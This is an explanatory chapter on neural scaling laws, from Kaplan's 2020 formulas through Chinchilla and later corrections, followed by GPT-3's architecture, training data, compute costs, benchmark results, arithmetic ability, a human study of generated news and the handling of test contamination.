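These runs train a different model from GPT-2, on different text, until it beats GPT-2's average on 22 tests. The price covers only the final run, not the experiments that led to it. Even so, a hobbyist can now train a model that matches GPT-2 on those tests for the price of a meal out. In 2019, OpenAI considered GPT-2 too risky to release in full.

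## The scaling laws of January 2020 and their correction

The four GPT-2 models suggested that a still larger one would do better, but they were too few to show how much better, or how much compute it would need. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict a transformer's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the compute used to train it.

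Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had already found similar regularities. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported that errors in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition fell along power laws as networks were trained on more data. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor.

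### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained decoder-only transformers ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings. All the training text came from an extended version of GPT-2's WebText, in portions of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the largest data set.

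They found one law for each resource, which holds as long as the other two are plentiful:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}, \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens in the data set and $C$ the compute in petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, which is what a machine doing $10^{15}$ FLOP per second completes in a day. The compute law applies to models of the best size for each compute budget.

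| Resource | Change in loss when it doubles | Change when it grows tenfold | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | −5% | −16% | 9,000 times |
| Data | −6% | −20% | 1,500 times |
| Compute | −3% | −11% | 1 million times |

Loss is a logarithm, so these small percentage changes correspond to larger changes in perplexity. The first law gives a loss of 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size and 1.93 for one ten times larger. This lowers perplexity from about 10 to about 7, equivalent to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens instead of 10.

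Compute follows from the other two quantities. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so

$$C \approx 6ND$$

with $D$ now counting every token the model reads, including repeats. A full run of the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters and 131 billion tokens, comes to $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or about 14 petaflop-days.

The model's shape mattered much less than its size. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower ones. Shape was still worth some attention, because under the first law, lowering the loss by 3 percent takes about one and a half times as many parameters. The team also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages. The loss there was slightly higher than on WebText but fell in step with it as models grew, so the improvement extended beyond the pages that Reddit users had liked.

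### Spending a compute budget

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. To find the best split, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula to the loss during training, where $S$ is the number of steps after an adjustment for batch size:

$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

Doubling the number of training steps cuts the second term by 41 percent, so it soon becomes small. After that, only a larger model lowers the loss much. According to the formula, it is best to stop training when the loss is still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. Compared with the common practice of training to within 2 percent of that level, stopping earlier achieves the same loss with 65 percent less compute, but requires a model with 2.7 times as many parameters.

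The resulting rule was

$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model with 5.4 times as many parameters on 1.9 times as many tokens. With a billion times the compute, the model should be almost 4 million times as large, but the data only 270 times. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". The exact size mattered less, since a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20 percent more compute.

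This advice is hard to reconcile with the first two laws, in which loss falls faster with data than with parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the conflict by the compute that extra data requires, but extra parameters require compute too, and under $C \approx 6ND$ doubling either one doubles the total. A better explanation is that the results come from different measurements. The data law describes models that reread a limited data set until they stopped improving, while the advice comes from the learning curves of models with plenty of text.

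Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a joint formula for size and data:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.74} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{0.103}$$

Minimising this for a fixed product $ND$ makes the best model size grow as $C$ to a power slightly below 0.6, which splits compute between parameters and data much more evenly than a power of 0.73. The formula allows for rereading the data, so it does not strictly apply to a single pass. Still, the team's own measurements contained a hint that the rule favoured parameters too strongly.

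### Where two of the laws cross

The team described the conflict in the paper. If data grows only as about $C^{0.26}$, the loss can fall no faster than roughly $C^{-0.03}$ under the data law, but it falls as $C^{-0.050}$ under the compute law. At some budget the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, so at least one of them must fail before that point.

Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. They warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They also conjectured that a model at this point might have learned all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 would be roughly the unpredictability of language.

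The paper described this point as many orders of magnitude away. But later the same year, GPT-3 used about 3,650 petaflop-days by the formula $6ND$, more than a third of the central estimate.

### Splitting a model across many chips

The rule was useful only to those who could train such large models, which did not fit on a single chip. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient and some running averages. GPT-2 therefore needs 24 gigabytes, which fits on a 32-gigabyte GPU of the time but leaves little room for intermediate results. A model with 175 billion parameters needs 2,800 gigabytes.

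One solution is to put different layers on different chips, as Sutskever's team had done with its LSTM in 2014. Chips then wait for one another unless several batches are on their way through the layers at once. Another is to split each layer. A feed-forward network divides neatly between two chips, $a$ and $b$, if each holds half the columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second:

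$$\max(0, xW_1)\,W_2 = \max(0, xW_1^a)\,W_2^a + \max(0, xW_1^b)\,W_2^b$$

Each chip computes one term, and the chips then only have to exchange and add the results. Attention heads work independently, so they can be divided among chips just as easily. NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM* (2019) applied this kind of model parallelism to language models with up to 8.3 billion parameters.

Microsoft reduced a different waste of memory. When many GPUs train on different examples in parallel, each normally keeps a full copy of the parameters, gradients and running averages. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) stored only a share of these on each GPU, and the GPUs exchanged the pieces they needed. Researchers could then train models of up to 13 billion parameters without splitting the layers' computations across GPUs. On 400 GPUs, the system trained models with over 100 billion parameters at 15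 petaflops. At that speed, training GPT-3 would have taken eight months, so a model of that size also needed a larger cluster.

In February 2020 Microsoft used these methods for a 17-billion-parameter model, described in its *Turing-NLG*. Corby Rosset, an applied scientist at Microsoft, said the work would have been impossible without ZeRO and DeepSpeed, the company's training library, according to ITPro's *Microsoft unveils 'largest ever' AI natural language model*. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) presented a model three times the size of GPT-3, which NVIDIA and Microsoft trained by combining their software. It had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

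### The Chinchilla experiment

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a similar model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues tested whether such models were too large for their compute budgets. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

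They estimated the best split in three ways. The first used the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Small models were too limited and large ones read too little text, so each budget produced a valley in the loss with the best size at the bottom. The third method fitted one formula to all the runs:

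$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The three methods gave best model sizes that grow as $C^{0.50}$, $C^{0.49}$ and $C^{0.46}$, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

As a test, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion), on 1.4 trillion tokens. This ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a widely used rule. According to the fitted constants listed in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024), Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.22. For Chinchilla the two terms are 0.09 and 0.14, so its avoidable loss should be 17 percent lower in total.

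| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects), % correct | 43.9 | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| RACE, high-school level, % correct | – | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage), % correct | 76.2 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics), % correct | 81.0 | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. Hoffmann and colleagues had also changed the optimiser and, slightly, the tokeniser and the mix of data, so the new split of compute between model size and training data may not explain the whole difference. Chinchilla also trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include test questions. The team had only two models of this size to compare, but the improvement was broad and in the direction they had predicted.

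OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, $C \approx 6ND$ becomes $120N^2$, and GPT-3's $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would have suited a model with about 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Running that model would also have taken 3.4 times less compute per token. To make good use of 175 billion parameters, OpenAI would have needed 3.7 trillion tokens according to the paper's table, or 4.2 trillion according to its text, and at least 12 times the training compute.

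But OpenAI had not followed the 2020 rule exactly. The rule gives 300 to 500 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute, depending on the batch size, so the company had already chosen a smaller model and more data than the rule recommended.

An even split also removes most of the contradiction between the laws of 2020. If data grows as $C^{0.5}$, the data law predicts that loss falls as $C^{-0.0475}$, almost as fast as under the compute law. The crossing point therefore probably resulted from the 2020 rule for allocating compute and did not mark the lowest loss any model could reach on text. In Chinchilla's formula, that minimum, $E$, is 1.69, very close to the conjectured 1.7, but the two teams used different text and tokens, so the match may be chance.

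### Why the first fit was off

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the way the step size changed during training. Kaplan and colleagues had let it shrink over 131 billion tokens in every run. When they evaluated a model after 10 billion tokens, the step size was still near its maximum, so the loss was higher than necessary. This made short training runs look worse than they were.

Two papers from June 2024 rejected this as the main cause. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the old result and corrected one factor at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The exponent in the table is $a$ in $N \propto C^a$.

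| Set-up (each row keeps the earlier corrections, except as noted) | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 set-up | 0.84 |
| Counts the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Step size shrinks to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimiser settings suit each model size; constant step size after warm-up | 0.50 |

Kaplan's team left the last layer, which scores some 50,000 possible tokens, out of its parameter counts. In a model with two layers of width 128, that layer has 6.4 million parameters, while the matrices the team counted have about 400,000. In GPT-2, the last layer adds only about 5 percent. Leaving it out makes small models look far smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with the compute budget than it actually does.

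During warm-up, the step size rises from near zero. In the 2020 experiment, warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, more than the smallest models should have been trained on in total. These models had to train longer to get past it, which made it look as if small budgets needed a lot of data and larger budgets needed only a little more.

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion by calculation. They used Chinchilla's formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan's team had trained, without counting the embedding parameters, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They attribute much of the discrepancy to this one choice, while Porian and colleagues needed several corrections. Part of the reason is that the 2020 paper contains two exponents, and each team was explaining a different one. Porian's team started from the uncorrected 0.88, which they approximately reproduced, while Pearce and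 Song were explaining the 0.73 in the paper's spending rule, which already includes a correction for batch size.

Chinchilla's analysis had errors too. Its third method gave a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, which is implausibly narrow for a few hundred training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data, disputed this interval, and refitted the formula, which gave an exponent of 0.51, closer to the results of the other two methods. With the refitted constants, an ideal split would have reached GPT-3's loss with about 60 percent of its compute, compared with about 40 percent under the original constants. Both figures assume that a formula fitted to DeepMind's data also holds for OpenAI's.

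### Allocation in 2025 and 2026

Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. But the finished model also uses about $2N$ FLOP for every token it processes, so a heavily used model should be smaller. According to the refitted formula, a 28-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens would have almost the same loss as Chinchilla. Training it would take 1.6 times as much compute, but running it would take only 40% as much per token. The savings would offset the extra training compute after about 4 trillion tokens, which a service handling 100 billion a day would reach in six weeks.

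Researchers call this overtraining. A rule of thumb in *on ai scaling*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts the resulting loss somewhat higher. By that rule, using ten times the best number of tokens per parameter is as bad as losing half the compute.

Developers of open models have moved far in this direction. The figures for 2022 to 2025 come from *training tokens per parameter*, a data set from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The last two models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks, so they have fewer active parameters than total parameters.

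| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per parameter in total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 484 | 16 |

By August 2025, recent open models were trained on about 20 times as much data per active parameter as Chinchilla's rule suggests, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Part of this gap reflects the shift to mixture-of-experts models. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that the best total size rises and the best active size falls as the share of active parameters shrinks. Training a mixture-of-experts model on 400 tokens per active parameter therefore need not mean as much overtraining as the same ratio would in a dense model such as Llama.

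Letting models try a problem many times strengthens the case for small models, because a smaller model can make more attempts for the same money. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included these attempts in the budget and found that the best models were much smaller and trained on far more text than under Chinchilla's rule. They confirmed this by training such models, but all had fewer than a billion parameters and the test questions were easy.

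Large developers mostly choose a ratio of tokens to parameters, train small models at that ratio and extrapolate the loss to the full budget, according to Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*. The choice of ratio therefore matters, and Chinchilla's formula may be a poor guide to it. It adds separate terms for size and data, whereas the team at Meta found that the two interact, as in Kaplan's joint formula. They raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power $k$, which makes the avoidable loss

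$$L - E = \left(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\right)^k$$

With $k = 1$ this is Chinchilla's formula. At the budgets of the largest models, the best ratios under the two formulas differ by a factor of 100. The new formula reduced the average error from 5.2 to 0.7 percent when the team predicted the loss of models beyond the range of their own experiments. On another group's data, it reduced the error only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent, so the evidence for it at large scale is mixed.

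### Lower loss and the case for larger runs

For models built and trained in the same way, a scaling law predicts the average loss on text like the training text, but not the score on any particular task. Chinchilla's accuracy was almost 11 points higher than Gopher's on RACE, the same on PIQA, and lower on four MMLU subjects, including formal logic. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

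A model's loss doesn't indicate how harmful its text will be either. When Hoffmann and colleagues had Chinchilla and Gopher write 25,000 passages without a prompt, a program that rates toxic language gave Chinchilla's passages an average score of 0.087 and Gopher's 0.081, a negligible difference.

Researchers also had no solid theory of why the laws held, so it was hard to know when to trust them. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives the even split from theoretical exponents, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters still depends on coefficients that researchers have to measure.

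The laws nevertheless changed the argument for spending money on a large model. A developer can usually afford only one training run at the largest size, and before 2020 it largely had to guess the result. With a scaling law, a company could train a series of small models, draw a line through their losses and estimate the loss at ten or a hundred times the compute. The line showed no sign of levelling off, and because the model's shape mattered so little, the company could reach the lower losses with a familiar design and more chips.

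The scaling laws also give a reason not to spend more on training. Each further 11 percent reduction in loss requires ten times as much compute. Larger runs make commercial sense only if small reductions in loss make models much more useful. The 2020 paper had no evidence that they do, and GPT-3 was the first large test.

Spending had been rising long before the paper. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers spent more. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. The two estimates cover different sets of models, but they show little sign that growth sped up sharply after 2020. The laws may have done less to speed up growth than to give companies a reason to continue as costs rose.

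Anthropic, which Kaplan and several of his co-authors helped found, spent 433 million dollars on compute in 2023 and nearly 10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These figures cover more than training, including the compute used to run the models for customers.

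## GPT-3 in May 2020: the model and its test results

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, to test whether a much larger language model would be more useful. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3 and seven smaller models, and reported how all eight performed on dozens of tasks without being fine-tuned for any of them.

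### Design and training

GPT-3 is a decoder-only transformer with nearly the same design as GPT-2. It has 96 layers of width 12,288, each with 96 attention heads whose keys are vectors of 128 numbers. The layers hold about 174 billion parameters, and the embeddings add about 0.6 billion. The model can process 2,048 tokens at a time, twice as many as GPT-2. At OpenAI's average of 0.7 words per token, that is about 1,400 words.

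The only architectural change from GPT-2 was that GPT-3's layers alternate between ordinary (dense) attention and a sparse kind, in which each token attends only to a band of nearby positions. This can't have saved much arithmetic, because in a layer this wide, dense attention between 2,048 positions takes only 1.4 percent as much computation as the weight matrices. The differences between GPT-2 and GPT-3 therefore come almost entirely from size, data and compute.

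All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 processed 3.2 million tokens per step for about 94,000 steps, and its peak learning rate was a tenth of the smallest model's. Training split both the individual matrices and the stack of layers across Nvidia V100 GPUs in a cluster that Microsoft provided. The finished model takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so loading it to run requires at least eleven 32-gigabyte GPUs.

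### The training text

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, whose quality had already troubled the makers of GPT-2. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text and kept 570 gigabytes. A simple classifier learned to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books from raw web pages, and then gave every page a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The filter compared this score with a random number, and the probability that a page survived works out as

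$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-9}$$

The team always kept pages that scored 1. The chance of keeping a page was 42 percent at a score of 0.9, 2.6 percent at 0.5, and 1 in 512 at 0. The team let in a few low-scoring pages on purpose, so that the text would not all resemble the reference collections. They also removed near-duplicates, which shrank the data by about another 10 percent.

During training, the higher-quality sources were sampled more often than in proportion to their size. The second percentage column gives each source's weight in the training mix.

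| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of collected tokens | Share of training text | Passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

GPT-3's training run went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. About 93 percent of the words were English. OpenAI had tried to remove other languages from GPT-2's data but left them in for GPT-3.

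### Compute, cost and energy

Training GPT-3 took about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 3,650 petaflop-days. Brown and colleagues put the largest T5 model at 382 petaflop-days and BERT Large at 6. The seven smaller GPT-3 models, which showed how each ability changes with size, together took about 516 petaflop-days, or 14 percent as much as the largest model.

OpenAI did not publish what the training cost. If each V100 sustained 25 trillion FLOP per second, a fifth of its peak speed, the run took about 3.5 million GPU-hours. At 1.50 dollars per GPU-hour, that comes to 5.2 million dollars. Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, estimated 4.6 million dollars in 2020, assuming slightly faster chips. Both figures leave out salaries, trial runs and the smaller models.

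The best-known estimate, by David Patterson and colleagues at Google in 2021, is that training GPT-3 used about 1,300 megawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 120 American homes use in a year. OpenAI estimated that the trained model used 0.4 kilowatt-hours to generate 100 pages of text, so training took as much electricity as generating more than 300 million pages.

### Zero, one or a few examples

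OpenAI tested GPT-3 using only prompts, without changing its parameters. One task was to restore a word whose inner letters had been shuffled. In one example, the instruction "Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:" was followed by the scrambled word, and the correct answer was "sticks".

| Setting | What follows the instruction | Correct answers on this task |
|---|---|---|
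| Zero-shot | "skicts =" | 2.3% |
| One-shot | One solved example, such as "criroptuon = corruption", then "skicts =" | 8.6% |
| Few-shot | 100 solved examples, then "skicts =" | 15.1% |

Most few-shot prompts had 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into 2,048 tokens. The team drew the examples at random from the task's training data. Where a task had separate development data, they used it to test several numbers of examples and chose the number that scored best. The few-shot scores therefore depend on somewhat more labelled data than the prompt contained, but far less than fine-tuning would need.

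For multiple-choice questions, GPT-3 did not have to write anything. The team computed the probability of each answer as a continuation of the prompt and took the highest, usually after adjusting for length. Some phrases are likely after almost any question, so on three of the tests they divided by the answer's probability after a neutral cue:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{"Answer:"})}$$

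### Stories, facts and translation

The power law for loss held for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. Across 42 benchmarks, average accuracy rose with model size in all three settings, and it rose fastest in the setting with several examples. In the table, scores are percentages of correct answers unless marked otherwise. For the three sets of factual questions, the last column gives the score of an 11-billion-parameter T5 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer from memory. For the other tests, it gives the best earlier result OpenAI found.

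| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Story Cloze (right ending for a story) | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 |
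| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage), F1 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| DROP (counting and sums from a passage), F1 | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| RACE (exam questions, high-school level) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| French to English, BLEU | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French, BLEU | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |

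GPT-3 did much better than GPT-2. With examples in the prompt, it answered 29.9 percent of the Natural Questions correctly, compared with 4.1 percent for GPT-2. GPT-2's F1 score on CoQA had been 55. On TriviaQA, few-shot GPT-3 beat a fine-tuned system that scored 68.0 by looking up answers in 21 million passages of text. The smaller T5 model was still ahead of GPT-3 on the Natural Questions, which require finer details from Wikipedia.

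The LAMBADA results show how much a prompt's format can matter. Nothing in a plain passage indicates that the next word must end it, so a language model also assigns probability to words that would continue the passage. In the few-shot prompts, the team put a blank at the end of each passage, followed by an arrow and the missing word. GPT-3 scored 86.4 percent with this format, compared with 77.8 percent with ordinary examples and no blanks, which was hardly better than its zero-shot score. With only one example in the new format, it scored lower than with none. Only the larger models benefited from the blanks, and the smallest model's score fell from 42.7 percent with no examples to 22.0 percent even with many.

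GPT-3 translated much better after seeing one example, perhaps because the example showed what kind of output was wanted. It was much better at writing English than other languages. It scored only 21.0 BLEU from English to Romanian, perhaps partly because OpenAI had built its tokeniser for GPT-2's mostly English text. Its score of 39.2 from French to English beat the best specialised system the team could find, but they suspected they had missed better ones. From English to French, GPT-3 did worse than the base transformer of 2017, which had scored 38.1 with roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute.

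A fine-tuned model also did better than GPT-3 on RACE. GPT-3 scored 46.8 percent on the high-school questions and about 58 percent on the easier middle-school ones. GPT-1, a model 1,500 times smaller, had scored 59.0 percent on the two together after fine-tuning. The comparison shows how much accuracy a company gave up in 2020 by writing a prompt instead of collecting labelled examples. It doesn't show which model could have learned more, because OpenAI had not fine-tuned GPT-3.

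### Comparing two sentences

GPT-3 failed almost completely at some tasks, including WiC, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In one item, an outfitter supplies everything for a safari in one sentence, and a man visits an outfitter to buy boots in the other. The official answer is that the meanings differ, a distinction many people would miss too. GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and none of the phrasings the team tried worked well.

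ANLI is an entailment test made up of questions that earlier models got wrong. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing gives about 33 percent. Few-shot GPT-3 scored 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 percent on the test's three rounds. Only the last score is clearly better than chance, and all the smaller models stayed at chance.

Brown and colleagues noticed that these tasks all involve comparing two pieces of text. They suspected that the cause was the decoder's mask, which hides the second sentence while the model processes the first. BERT's score on SQuAD fell by ten points when it read from left to right, which fits this explanation. But OpenAI did not train a large model without the mask, so the explanation remained a guess.

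WiC and RTE, the entailment test on which GPT-1 had done badly, both belong to SuperGLUE, a set of eight difficult language tasks. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. BERT Large averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples, and the best system averaged 89.0. GPT-3's results varied widely between tasks. It scored 92.0 on COPA, which asks for the cause or effect of an event, compared with 70.6 for BERT Large, but it did no better than guessing on WiC.

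### Arithmetic

OpenAI also wrote 2,000 problems for each of ten kinds of arithmetic, such as "What is 98 plus 45?" An answer counted only if every digit was right.

| Task, few-shot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
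| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Three single digits with brackets, such as 6+(4×8) | 21.3% |

The model with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit sums about half the time and other arithmetic problems less than 10 percent of the time. No one could have predicted from its loss that a model 13 times larger could add three-digit numbers. Part of the jump comes from the scoring, though. An answer counts only if every digit is right, so steady improvement on single digits can look like a sudden new ability. If a model gets each of three digits right 46 percent of the time, independently, it solves about 10 percent of the problems. At 93 percent per digit, it solves 80 percent.

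GPT-3 probably did not just memorise sums from the web. The team searched the training text for the three-digit test problems, written with a plus or minus sign or in words, and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search would have missed a sum in a table or with its two numbers swapped, but there are a million possible three-digit additions, and it is hard to believe that the web contains 80 percent of them in some other form. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating.

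GPT-3 had not learned to add by the method taught in school. Someone using that method who gets 93 percent of the digits right in three-digit sums should solve about 69 percent of five-digit sums, but GPT-3 solved fewer than 10 percent. Its tokeniser cuts longer numbers into uneven pieces, which probably made them harder to add.

GPT-3 had difficulty working with letters for the same reason. Given 100 examples, it removed stray punctuation from inside a word 67 percent of the time, although it does not receive the word's letters separately. But it restored words spelled backwards, such as "stcejbo" for "objects", less than 1 percent of the time.

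### News articles that people took for real

In the experiment that drew most attention to the risks of GPT-3, people tried to spot its writing. The team picked 25 articles from the news site newser.com that were not in the training data, and gave the models the headline and subtitle of each. GPT-3 tended to reply to a lone headline as if it were a tweet, so the prompt also contained three earlier news articles. It produced texts of about 200 words. A program chose among five versions of each by length alone, so that nobody could pick the best one.

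About 80 people in the United States took the quiz for each model. They read 25 articles, half of them by journalists, and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". Accuracy is the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know". Random guessing would average 50 percent.

| Author of the machine-written articles | Accuracy | 95% interval |
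|---|---|---|
| A deliberately bad model | 86% | 83–90% |
| GPT-3 Small (125 million parameters) | 76% | 72–80% |
| GPT-3 XL (1.3 billion) | 62% | 59–65% |
| GPT-3 13B | 55% | 52–58% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 52% | 49–54% |

People spent longer on the larger models' articles but were worse at recognising them. In a second experiment, with 12 Reuters stories and generated texts of about 500 words, accuracy was again 52 percent for GPT-3's texts, and 88 percent for the bad model's. Only 12 percent of people recognised the most convincing fake, about a split in the United Methodist Church. In the least convincing one, which 61 percent recognised, a television host told the actor Joaquin Phoenix three times in a row that he could change his mind.

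The result is strong evidence that GPT-3 could imitate the style of news writing, at least in short items read by non-experts. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 could deceive people in practice, because participants were not allowed to look anything up. GPT-3 had no information about the events in the headlines, so it made up the details, and a reader who checked a name or a date could often have found the errors. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) listed such results among its main findings but rightly limited the claim to "some constrained applications".

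### The contamination bug

Before training GPT-3, OpenAI tried to remove test questions from the training data with a program that searched for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a test. The program was meant to delete each match and the 200 characters on either side, but a bug made it fail on long documents such as books. The team discovered this only after training GPT-3, and decided that retraining it would cost too much.

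OpenAI measured how much overlap between the tests and the training text had affected GPT-3's scores. For each test, its researchers flagged every question that shared a run of words with the training text, usually 8 to 13 words long, and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. If GPT-3 had been reciting answers, it should have done worse on the remaining questions.

| Test | Flagged questions | Score on all questions | Score on clean questions |
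|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 43% | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| TriviaQA | 17% | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| Winograd schemas | 60% | 88.6 | 86.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| DROP | 93% | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 99% | 44.3 | 54.1 |

Most scores barely changed when GPT-3 was tested only on "clean" questions, those not flagged as overlapping with its training text. The large changes for DROP and QuAC mean little, because so few clean questions were left (38 out of 7,353 for QuAC). In every DROP and QuAC match that Brown and colleagues inspected, the training text contained the passage but not the questions or answers. The overlap was more serious for the Winograd schemas, since 132 of the 273 were in the training text in some form. For PIQA, a model 25 times smaller lost about as much on the clean questions as GPT-3 did. A small model can memorise less, so Brown and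 colleagues suspected that the flagged questions were easier. They could not prove it, and marked the PIQA and Winograd results with an asterisk. They also dropped several language-modelling tests that were almost entirely in the training text.

The clean questions may be easier or harder than the rest for reasons unrelated to memorization. Such a difference could hide the effect of contamination, and more careful matching would not fix this. The method also misses questions that have been reworded or translated. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if these errors cancelled out on dozens of tests at once. Contamination probably inflated a few of GPT-3's scores by a few points and doesn't explain its overall performance.

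### Learning a task or recognising it

GPT-3's parameters don't change while it processes a prompt, but its answers improve when the prompt contains more examples. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, but left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training. They thought the answer could differ from task to task.

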